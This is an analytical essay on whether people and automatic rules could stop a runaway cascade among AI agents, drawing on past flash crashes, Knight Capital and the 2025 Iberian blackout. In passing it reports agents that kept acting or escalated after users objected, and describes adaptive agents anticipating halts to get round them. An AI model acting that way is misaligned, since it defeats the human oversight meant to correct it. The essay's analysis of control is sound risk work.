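# Whether people and institutions would stop a runaway cascade among AI agents in time

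## The claim that people would step in, and what it assumes

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and acts by itself, for example by placing orders, moving money or changing software. When many companies' agents deal with one another, a small error in one can set off reactions in the others, and some researchers fear that this could grow into a catastrophe. A common reply is that people would notice and stop it, as they are said to have done when automated trading disrupted the stock market.

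In an invented example of the kind of cascade people would have to stop, a medicines wholesaler's agent misreads a harbour notice one morning and tells its customers to expect a two-week delay. The purchasing agents of three pharmacy chains place double orders with other wholesalers. Those wholesalers' pricing agents raise prices as demand jumps, and the agents of several hospital groups, set to buy early when prices climb, order four months' supply. The wholesalers now owe the manufacturers far more than usual, so a bank's credit agent freezes their accounts, and the manufacturers' agents hold back deliveries to any firm with a frozen account. By evening the manufacturers' warehouses are full and pharmacies are turning patients away. No drug was short that morning, and every agent after the first did roughly what its owner had set it up to do.

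A cascade is a chain of reactions among automated systems in which each one's output sets off the next and the harm grows. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI trading systems, describes the flash crash of 6 May 2010 in much the same way. US share prices fell very fast that day, and the fall largely reversed within half an hour. According to the study, participants that responded correctly to their inputs amplified a shock that none of them had caused alone. A search for the faulty agent may therefore find very little.

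A halt is any action that stops or slows the systems in a cascade, whether a person or a rule triggers it. A pharmacy chain could switch off its purchasing agent, or a cap on order sizes could block the double orders. The point of no return is the moment after which society can no longer undo the harm without sacrificing more than it can bear. A halt comes in time if it takes effect before then. This sets a high bar for catastrophe. Some patients in the example might die before anyone acts, and the halt would still be in time if supplies recovered within the week.

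*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, a November 2025 essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, discusses a book he co-wrote and opens with a fictional cascade in July 2028. A minor bug disables a large provider of internet traffic management, and internet companies' agents start up servers at rival cloud firms. The agents there treat the flood of requests as a possible cyberattack and lock out new customers. Other companies fall back on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Millions of self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances, while small investors' trading agents chase the swings in share prices. Hundreds of people die. The essay warns that agents could produce something like a flash crash across all networked systems even when each does exactly what it is meant to do, and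 that agents able to learn and rewrite themselves would make it harder to work out what was happening and how to stop it.

People do stop the fictional cascade. The authorities close all the markets, IT teams work to restore service, and some order returns after days of chaos. That halt comes in time by the definition above. The story is therefore compatible with the claim that people would step in, but they do so only after the damage is terrible.

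### The sceptical argument

The strongest version of the argument against catastrophe is that people would notice a runaway cascade, because it would empty shelves and bank accounts, and would then stop it. It would cost money to people with lawyers, engineers and access to ministers, who would have every reason to end it. People would also care more about stopping a catastrophe than about the small harms they allow to continue for years. The machines depend on electricity, passwords and network links, which people can cut off or revoke. A cascade big enough to threaten a whole society would have to pass through many organisations, any of which might stop it. Agents that serve their owners well should also help by warning them. Past flash crashes did not ruin the economy, and regulators wrote better rules afterwards.

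That argument is a reconstruction from parts published separately. Several come from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They offer the 2010 crash as a good example of how regulation can follow automation into areas where mistakes have serious consequences. The crash led to new curbs on trading such as circuit breakers, which pause activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a limit. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in requiring human approval for every action, because they expect it to become rubber-stamping or to lose out to less careful competitors. They prefer monitoring that calls in a person when a system departs from its expected behaviour, fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state, and designs that make actions reversible. Where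 a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the overall system. They also expect market forces to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. If a robot sent to get paperclips stole them or ignored traffic laws, they write, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign".

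These claims concern one system or one industry at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor state some reservations that bear on whether the claims extend to a cascade among many firms' agents. They allow that a single deployer could be so large that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and give the example of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. They note that regulators could act too late if adoption were very rapid, although they had seen no such case in consequential tasks. They leave out military AI. Their discussion of social media is perhaps the most relevant. Regulators were slow to act there, and, unlike in transport, it is very hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Tracing harm is probably even harder in a cascade, because there may be no defective product to find.

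In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee defends a related position against the fear that competition will force firms to hand ever more control to agents. He concedes that approving each step worked badly when he used the coding agent Claude Code, because he often did not understand its commands and soon gave it blanket permission for many of them. He proposes restricting what each agent can reach (security engineers call this least privilege), keeping records that let people roll back bad changes, and reviewing work before it goes live. He thinks the delay from review matters little because most large decisions take a long time to carry out in the physical world. For example, a week spent checking a factory's blueprint adds little to the year it takes to build.

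This is persuasive for factories, but purchase orders and credit freezes take effect in seconds, and every agent in the medicines example stayed within its permissions. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argues more generally that highly capable agents could develop problematic behaviours when they interact, even if no individual agent has goals at odds with its user's. Lee's precautions would still help somewhat. Denying a hospital agent permission to buy four months' supply at once would have weakened the cascade, even if nobody had foreseen it.

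### Six premises that can fail separately

For people to stop a cascade in time, six things have to be true.

1. **Someone notices.** Each pharmacist sees one late delivery. The pattern shows only to someone with a view of several firms' orders.
2. **They understand enough.** They need no full explanation, but they do need to know what to switch off. Once the bank has frozen the accounts, stopping the hospitals' agents achieves little.
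3. **They are willing to stop it.** A pharmacy chain that stops buying while its rivals carry on may end up with the empty shelves.
4. **They have the power to stop it.** The bank can release the accounts. It has no authority over anyone's purchasing agent.
5. **The halt holds.** The agents do not find another route to the same result, and the loop does not start again when their owners reconnect them.
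6. **Society can function afterwards.** Somebody has to be able to take orders and send out medicines while the agents are off.

People need time to notice a cascade, understand it, decide what to do and act. The total, called the halting time, has to be shorter than the time from the start of the cascade to the point of no return.

There is some evidence that these assumptions can fail in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases in which agents failed the people they worked for. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop the action before it took effect, for example because the agent completed a consequential step without pausing for approval. In another 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or take over, but did not regain control. Errors can also be hard to notice. In 114 of 152 incidents with less autonomous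 agents, the error was in a finished output that looked just like a correct one. These counts don't give a failure rate, because the collection contains only failures, and the cases involve agents and their users, which is very different from a cascade across an economy.

Listing six premises may make the sceptical argument look weaker than it is. To use illustrative figures, if each premise has a 90 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold for a single would-be rescuer is only 53 per cent (0.9⁶). But if ten organisations each have a 30 per cent chance of ending the cascade, and only one needs to succeed, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a single break in the chain ends the cascade or many firms have to stop together. The 97 per cent figure also assumes that the organisations are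 independent, and ten that rely on the same cloud provider may all lose their view of events at the same moment.

### The main objections

The claim that people would step in assumes that those in charge are willing to stop the systems. They may not be if the economy depends on the systems so heavily that switching them off would itself do great harm. This dependence can build up without raising any alarm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that the 2010 crash took minutes, while the move to automated high-frequency trading that preceded it took years. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) presents an extreme case in stories where automated companies become so bound up with basic needs that people are "unable to stop them from operating".

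Opacity, the inability of people to see or explain what interacting systems are doing, casts doubt on the premises that people would notice a cascade and understand it. The theoretical case for expecting opacity is fairly good. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites work showing that chaotic dynamics can arise in many settings where several agents learn at once, and can become the norm as the number of agents grows. However, it reports no known examples in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

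The objection from lost manual fallback is that the staff, skills, tools and procedures for doing the work without the automated system may be gone. If so, society may not be able to function after a halt. Operators may also be less willing to stop the agents, since an operator who knows that nobody can do the job by hand has a good reason to leave them running.

A further objection is that past flash crashes are a poorer guide to what AI agents would do. The trading programs of 2010 were not AI agents, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that autonomous agents would probably have more flexible means of exploiting a disturbance, or even of triggering one strategically. Adaptive agents can also respond to a halt, or to the expectation of one, which weakens the assumption that the halt will hold. If purchasing agents learn that a cap on orders usually takes effect at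 noon, they may buy everything at eleven. Agents may also worsen a crash without acting strategically. By a calculation in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, 400 agents deepen a crash of the 2010 kind from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent with no attacker and no compromised agent. Flexibility could also help people intervene, because an owner can tell an AI agent in ordinary language to stop, but the record on that is mixed at best. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the user's objection reached the agent, which carried on or even escalated.

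### Stopping by people, stopping by rule, and repair

"We would stop it" can mean that people stop the cascade while it is running, that automatic rules stop it, or that people repair the damage afterwards. Evidence for one of these may not support the others.

A kill switch stops a system and cancels its pending actions, but a person has to use it, so all six premises have to hold at the time. A circuit breaker acts without anyone on duty having to notice or understand the problem first. Whoever sets it up, however, has to understand in advance which quantity to measure and where to set the limit. A limit on share prices would not have helped the pharmacies. The rule also has to be enforced somewhere the agent cannot ignore it. A stop-loss, for example, is a rule that closes a position once losses reach a set level. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the academic trading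 systems it examined enforces one outside the language model that makes the trades.

Automatic protection can also spread the trouble. The bank's credit freeze in the medicines example was a safety rule, and it worked as designed for the bank. The lock-outs at the cloud firms and the rolling blackouts in the fictional cascade of 2028 were safety rules too. Each protected one organisation by passing a shock to the next, so the number of safeguards at individual firms is weak evidence of whether the whole system would stop.

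If a cascade ends on its own, people can repair the damage without having stopped it, as long as the damage can still be undone. Kapoor and Narayanan give a good historical example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites. The lasting solution was faster patching, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in this kind of resilience against AI risks, and they admit that the policy record so far is "underwhelming". The worms are evidence that societies can recover from a bad surprise and learn from it, which is valuable as long as they can survive the first one.

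Sceptics can cite the 2010 flash crash to support any of the three. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it for the curbs on trading that came later. Whether the crash also shows people or rules stopping a cascade depends on what ended the fall that afternoon.

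## What stopped earlier flash crashes

On 6 May 2010, the most active US stock-index future stopped falling when an exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. The exchange had written the rule in advance, and nobody decided that afternoon to use it. Individual shares kept falling after the pause, and people played a larger part there, first making the fall worse and then helping to stop it. The pound's crash in October 2016 and the European share crash of May 2022 ended in other ways.

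### 6 May 2010

The main account of the day is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US regulators for futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5 per cent. Standing offers to buy the E-mini had also shrunk, from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

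At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its program sold at a target rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of this size, the company traded partly by hand and used programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

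High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts. They rarely hold much for long, so at 2:41 they began to sell, and volume rose. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, which created the feedback. Other firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, passing the same positions back and forth, but their holdings grew by only about 200. Standing offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

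At 2:45:28 the CME's circuit breaker, called Stop Logic, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price had just dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, according to Senate testimony on behalf of the exchange's owner (Duffy, 2010). Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not trade. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

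CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the rally that followed. CME has an obvious interest in that explanation, but a CFTC and SEC (2010) presentation also dates the rebound from the pause. The timing is good but inconclusive evidence, because this kind of circuit breaker trips when prices are moving at their most extreme, and they might often calm down after such a moment without a pause. Separating the pause's effect from a natural recovery would require comparing many pauses. After the pause, the market still had far fewer standing orders than before, although the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, according to the futures industry body FIA.

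Nobody stopped the fund's program, which had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause and sold the rest into a rising market until about 2:51. The pause therefore worked without anyone finding the program that had set off the fall or switching it off, which supports the sceptic's view.

Individual shares did not recover when the E-mini did. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share throughout the day, had set their systems to stop after unusually large price moves so that staff could assess the situation. Many stopped at about 2:45, and staff had to decide whether to resume. They considered whether the prices were bad data, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with one half of a deal. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew completely. Others traded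 by hand, but volume in many shares had risen nearly tenfold, and they could keep up with only some of them.

With so few buyers left, an order to sell at any price could end up at a stub quote. Market makers posted these token offers, sometimes of a single cent, to meet their duty to quote a price, and did not expect anyone to accept them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, but over 98 per cent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00 p.m. people had checked their data and systems, buyers and sellers had come back, and most prices were sensible again.

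Each firm was prudent to withdraw, but together the withdrawals deepened the collapse in the shares they abandoned. The same people then ended the collapse by returning to the market. This second part of the crash is better evidence for human judgement than the five-second pause, because staff needed only about 15 minutes to conclude that the prices were wrong. However, they were deciding whether to trade, and none of them could halt the market.

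After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price. An investor's sale at half the 2:40 price therefore stood. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* counts 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. The main stock indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day.

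Understanding the crash took much longer. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after twelve days (SEC 2010), and their final report is dated 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Without waiting for that report, the SEC proposed a circuit breaker within two weeks that would pause trading in any share whose price moved 10 per cent or more in five minutes, as WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes* reported. In November it approved rules against stub quotes.

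### The pound, 7 October 2016

The pound's crash shows what can happen when a trading pause covers only part of a market. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, reconstructed the crash almost second by second in *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017). At 00:07 London time, when few people trade sterling, the pound fell from $1.26 to below $1.25 in eight seconds. The *Financial Times* article about Brexit that early commentary blamed appeared after the fall had begun. The BIS found almost no hard evidence of a typing error or market abuse, but could not rule out either.

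During the pound's flash crash, the falling price led to more selling. Banks that deal in currency options, which are contracts whose value depends on a later price, protect themselves by trading the currency. As the pound fell, many of them needed to sell more pounds. Customers' stop-loss orders added to the selling. The Bank for International Settlements estimated that hedging and customers' orders could have produced up to about £3.5 billion of sales on the way down, compared with the just over £2 billion handled by the two trading platforms it examined in the ten minutes around the crash.

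One of those platforms was the CME, which trades sterling futures. At 00:07:15 its software paused them for ten seconds. Most sterling trading happens elsewhere, either directly between banks or on dozens of electronic platforms, and two of the main ones had no circuit breakers. The pound kept falling there, from $1.24 to $1.20 in 19 seconds. Some market makers used CME futures to set their own prices and offset their risks. With futures paused, they had less information for setting prices, and several kinds of firm stopped quoting them.

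The BIS could not separate the effect of the first pause from the effect of the fall just before it. It cautiously concluded that the futures halts may have made the disorder worse. It came to a similar view about 24 August 2015, when circuit breakers stopped trading in some parts of the share market but not others.

The pound reached its low on the main platform, $1.1491, at 00:07:41, almost 9 per cent below its starting point. By 00:08 it was trading between $1.20 and $1.22. The CME's first two-minute halt began at 00:09:29, so it cannot have caused this rebound. A floor on the futures price had taken effect at 00:07:29, but the pound kept falling elsewhere for another 12 seconds. The forced selling probably ran out. According to the BIS's figures, the potential sales from hedging and stop-loss orders levelled off at about the prices where the pound hit bottom.

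Some of the staff on duty at that hour had little experience of trading sterling and could take only small risks, which may have slowed the recovery. Firms that withdrew stayed out for two to 30 minutes. A few systems restarted automatically, but many needed a manager's permission. By about 00:20 the pound had settled roughly 2.2 per cent below its earlier level.

No authority could cancel trades for the whole market. Firms cancelled or repriced some trades under private agreements. The lowest price of the night mattered for certain contracts, but traders told the BIS that they had not felt able even to agree on that price because they feared breaking competition rules.

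### The Citigroup order, 2 May 2022

The European crash of 2022 is the only one of the three in which somebody found and cancelled the faulty order. By then prices had probably already recovered.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority fined Citigroup's London trading business. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index, creating an order for $444 billion. Because a data feed was down, the field that the trader checked multiplied the quantity by −1 instead of by the index price of about $7,684. It showed −58 million, roughly what the trader expected. A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override.

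Automatic limits blocked $255 billion of Citigroup's sell order. The remaining $189 billion went to a program meant to spread the sales over the day, and further controls suspended most of it as the program ran. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries that day, which was a public holiday in Britain.

Selling began at 08:56 London time, and within five minutes an index of continental European shares was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8 per cent, and the sharpest European fall began at about 08:58, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022). Nasdaq Stockholm (2024) found that the drop on its markets lasted about seven minutes before prices returned to roughly their earlier levels, which puts the recovery at about 09:05.

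The trader noticed something wrong at 09:07, after opening a risk screen to check a junior colleague's entry, and needed several attempts to cancel the order, succeeding at 09:10:30. Citigroup said that day that "within minutes, we identified the error and corrected it" (quoted by Fortune, 2022). This was accurate, but on these timings the market had corrected itself about five minutes before Citigroup did.

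Citigroup had teams whose job was to catch such errors. The staff of the usual desk were on leave. The desk covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, while its staff rang other desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

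What ended this fall is less clear than in 2010. Citigroup's suspensions reduced the selling. Bose-Mullick's *Flash crash* reports that trading also halted on a number of markets. FX Empire's *Better derivatives data needed after LME nickel halt, says EU watchdog* reported that the head of the EU's markets regulator cited the event as an example of the central role of circuit breakers. Buyers must have returned too, because Citigroup was still selling fast at 09:07. How much feedback contributed to the fall is also unclear. Turnover on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges rose to about five times the average, so others did join in, but much of the fall may have been the direct effect of one huge order on a quiet morning. These uncertainties make this case weaker evidence about cascades than the other two.

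Nasdaq saw no reason to cancel any trades, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* (2022), and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two British fines totalled about £61.6 million. Within two weeks of the crash, the bank capped the total value of such orders in London at $4 billion. Its New York desk had had a similar cap since 2013, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists repeated warnings to the bank about its trading controls from 2018 onwards. People do learn from crashes, but this bank needed one before it extended New York's safeguard to London, nine years later.

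### Who or what ended the falls

None of these official accounts describes a person halting a market while it was falling. The 2010 pause was automatic, and in all three cases prices recovered because people and programs started buying again. The BIS compared the pound's crash with five other sudden currency moves and did not credit a trading halt with steadying any of them.

| Currency move | Size and speed | Recovery | What steadied the price, according to the BIS |
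|---|---|---|---|
| Yen, March 2011 | Rose about 4% in 25 minutes | Not stated | Hedge funds and small investors bought dollars, and market makers returned |
| Swiss franc, January 2015 | Rose about 41% in 20 minutes | Over 60% of the move within another 20 minutes | The Swiss National Bank traded within a price range |
| US dollar against the euro, March 2015 | Fell about 2% in minutes | Most of the move | Long-term investors and companies bought dollars |
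| New Zealand dollar against the yen, August 2015 | Fell about 10% in two minutes | About all of it within 35 minutes | Nothing clear |
| South African rand, January 2016 | Fell about 8% in ten minutes | 75% within four hours | Nothing clear |

The Swiss National Bank's intervention in the franc is the best example of an authority stepping in during the turmoil. It is an odd precedent because the bank had set off the move itself by dropping its limit on the franc's value and, as the issuer of francs, could sell as many as it liked. By contrast, when US government bond prices jumped and fell back within minutes in October 2014, the futures exchange never halted trading.

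A pause in trading probably helped in 2010, was unnecessary in 2014 and may have done harm in 2016. In each recovery, somebody was willing to trade in the other direction. These crashes are evidence that a cascade among trading programs can end quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that those in charge would see the cascade and stop it. People contributed most reliably afterwards, by cancelling trades, imposing fines and rewriting rules.

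### The selection effect

Even the claim that such cascades usually end quickly needs care, because the definition of a flash crash includes recovery. *Factbox-European 'flash crash' was latest of many globally over the past decade* (McCrank, 2022), a Reuters survey of past cases, describes a flash crash as an event in which a price quickly drops "before bouncing back".

Suppose that automated trading causes 100 sudden falls, of which 95 reverse within the hour. Journalists call those 95 flash crashes and use other words for the remaining five, such as collapse or bankruptcy. Anyone who then studies flash crashes will find that every one of them recovered, and would find the same if only 20 of the 100 had reversed. The list of flash crashes therefore cannot show how often cascades recover, however long it grows. It is growing, at least for government bonds, where *Flash crashes on sovereign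 bond markets* (Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues, 2022) connects the spread of automated trading with more frequent flash crashes.

A fair test would choose the cases before anyone looked at how they ended. For example, a researcher could take every fall of more than 5 per cent within ten minutes and count how many reversed. The BIS warned of a sudden move that does not correct itself and leaves a market stuck at a price with no basis in economic fundamentals. This test would include such a fall, but a list of flash crashes would leave it out, because the usual definition requires the price to recover.

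Despite the selection effect, cases that recovered can still show how recovery happens. A lasting collapse of a major stock market caused by trading programs would be hard to overlook, so the sceptic can fairly count the lack of a famous recent example as some evidence about large, regulated markets. It is little evidence about cascades in places without those markets' protections.

### What made recovery possible, and where else it holds

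Traders could recognise a price of one cent as absurd because they had a fair idea of what the company was worth. Some other systems also have a known normal value to check against. Engineers know what frequency a power grid should run at, and in the medicines example a hospital could compare its agent's order with what it used last month. But there is no correct value to return to when a fear comes true because enough agents act on it. The bank in the medicines example faces this problem, since freezing the wholesalers' accounts could itself make them insolvent.

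A falling price also gives firms that still have money a reason to buy. In the 2016 crash, no large institution whose failure could have threatened the financial system suffered material losses, so plenty of firms were able to buy. Many still stayed out of the market and told the BIS that they were content to have done so. During a shortage, incentives can make the problem worse, because a hospital that expects medicines to run out does best by ordering early. High prices eventually attract new supply, but factories take far longer than fifteen minutes to produce it.

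The CME could stop all trading in the E-mini at once, and the US share exchanges were few enough to agree on one rule for cancelling trades after the close. Nobody had that kind of control over sterling trading. A cascade through pharmacies, wholesalers and banks would resemble the sterling market much more closely than the E-mini. A regional power grid might be closer to the E-mini if one operator controls it.

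Exchanges could also undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. This helped investors who had sold shares for a penny, but it did not cause the rebound, which happened before the exchanges agreed on a rule for cancellations. The prospect of cancellation may even have slowed the recovery, since it was one of market makers' worries as they decided whether to return. Outside finance, firms that have kept good records can reverse a mistaken payment or purchase order, but some errors, such as a missed dose of insulin, cannot be reversed.

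Markets were an unusually hard test in one respect, because prices fell so quickly. The E-mini's steepest fall lasted under five minutes and the pound's less than one, so people had almost no chance to act before a rule or a buyer stopped the fall. Medicines move by lorry, and a cascade that took days to empty the shelves would give people far longer to intervene than any trader had in these crashes.

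## How much time there is, and how much a halt takes

People can stop a cascade in time only if they are quicker than the harm:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return*

The left side is the halting time. Both times are measured from the start of the cascade, so an hour before anyone notices counts in full. An operator who shuts the system down before understanding the fault saves time, while a failed repair means returning to the second stage. A circuit breaker, like the one that triggered the five-second pause of 2010, reduces the halting time to little more than the time to act.

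The right side depends mostly on how fast the harm grows. Suppose the harm starts at L₀, doubles every d minutes and becomes unbearable at L. After t minutes it stands at L₀ × 2^(t/d), so the time available is

*d × log₂(L/L₀)*

The logarithm is the number of doublings from the starting level to the unbearable one. A loss that grows from $1 million to $1 billion doubles about ten times (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97). People would have about ten minutes to stop it if it doubled every minute, or about ten days if it doubled every day.

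| Harm doubles every | Time until it has grown a thousandfold | Growth while people take 20 minutes to halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | 10 minutes | About a millionfold |
| 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | Fourfold |
| Hour | 10 hours | 26 per cent |
| Day | 10 days | 1 per cent |

By this formula, slowing a cascade gains far more time than raising the amount of harm society can bear. If society can bear twice as much harm, people gain the time of one more doubling, which is one minute in the fastest case, whereas if the harm doubles half as often, all ten doublings take twice as long. Anyone who judges the danger by the damage so far will tend to wait too long, because the harm is only about 3 per cent of the unbearable level five minutes into the fastest case, and still only half of it a minute before the end.

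Real cascades rarely double at a steady rate. A broken machine that repeats one mistake does damage at a roughly constant rate. Growth can speed up as safety margins run out, and it slows when there is little left to sell, withdraw or switch off. In a flash crash, prices rebound. Harm can also keep growing after the cascade has ended, for example while a city stays without electricity. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how much depends on speed than for predicting a deadline.

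### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, traded hundreds of millions of shares by mistake in about 45 minutes. The fault was inside one firm, so the episode is much better evidence about how long a halt takes than about how cascades spread. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

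In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The routine split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the original. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and had not retested the routine.

The first warning came at 8:01 on the morning of the failure, 89 minutes before the market opened. It was one of 97 e-mails mentioning the router and the old routine that an internal system sent staff before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

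When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began turning customers' orders into a stream of new ones. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Senior staff saw at the opening that a large position was building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. Their monitoring screen did not display account limits or send alerts, and it lagged when volume was high. By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. At that average pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in under a second.

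Finding the cause took much longer. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades came from, and the router kept trading while they searched. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because customers' orders carried a marker that both the new and the old code responded to, so the old routine started up on those servers too.

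Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes, though the final loss depended on what the unwanted shares fetched. Knight noticed the problem almost as soon as the market opened, and it owned the router, so it needed nobody's permission to switch it off. Staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault and deciding what to do. They could have disconnected the whole router without knowing which server was faulty, but Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If the losses grew evenly, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept them to about $50 million.

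This halt came well in time for the economy, although other investors traded at distorted prices. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight made up over half of the trading in them. Knight fared much worse. Its loss caused serious capital problems, and within a year its parent company had combined with another firm.

### Twenty-seven seconds on the Iberian grid

On 28 April 2025 a cascade cut all power to mainland Spain and Portugal. Once it was under way, no operator could have stopped it by hand. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The times in this table come from the panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

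| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and frequency swing back and forth in two episodes, and operators calm both |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
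| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Iberian system collapses completely |
| 12:44 | A first line from France carries power again |
| 18:36 | A first line between Spain and Portugal carries power again |
| 00:22 next day | Operators finish restoring Portugal's transmission grid |
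| About 04:00 | Operators finish restoring Spain's |

Many power plants help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that does no useful work but affects voltage. They also disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher and made the next plant disconnect, much as the credit freeze passed the problem on in the medicines example. The second large loss came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about one second after the second, so the losses did not follow a steady doubling.

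In the preceding half hour, operators had calmed the two episodes of swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage. Shunt reactors could lower it again, and at 12:32 about 58 per cent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was in use. Staff had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings had pushed the voltage down. Reconnecting a reactor took a manual decision and some processing time, so even a controller who understood the problem perfectly at 12:32:57 would probably have been too late.

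Automatic defences did start in time. They cut off customers to save the rest of the system, as designed, but their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, which makes the frequency fall, and not for a rapid rise in voltage. Protective devices also cut the lines to France automatically. This probably helped, as the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance apart from a small area near the border. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also recommended automatic control of the reactors.

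More than 50 million people lost electricity. The collapse took 27 seconds from the first large disconnection, and restoring Spain's transmission grid took more than 15 hours, about 2,000 times as long. Society could withstand the blackout because the harm from a blackout grows over hours and days, as batteries run down and food spoils. Society therefore depended on operators repairing the grid in time, which they did, although they had no chance of halting the collapse.

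France and Morocco also helped, because their grids were still working and could supply power to restart parts of Spain. Some power stations can start without outside electricity, which engineers call a black start. Several attempts to rebuild regions this way failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier failures. Telephone links to local grid companies and power stations also broke down. If the cascade had taken down France's grid as well, the repair would have taken longer, but it is impossible to tell from this case how much longer.

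### Four days for Silicon Valley Bank

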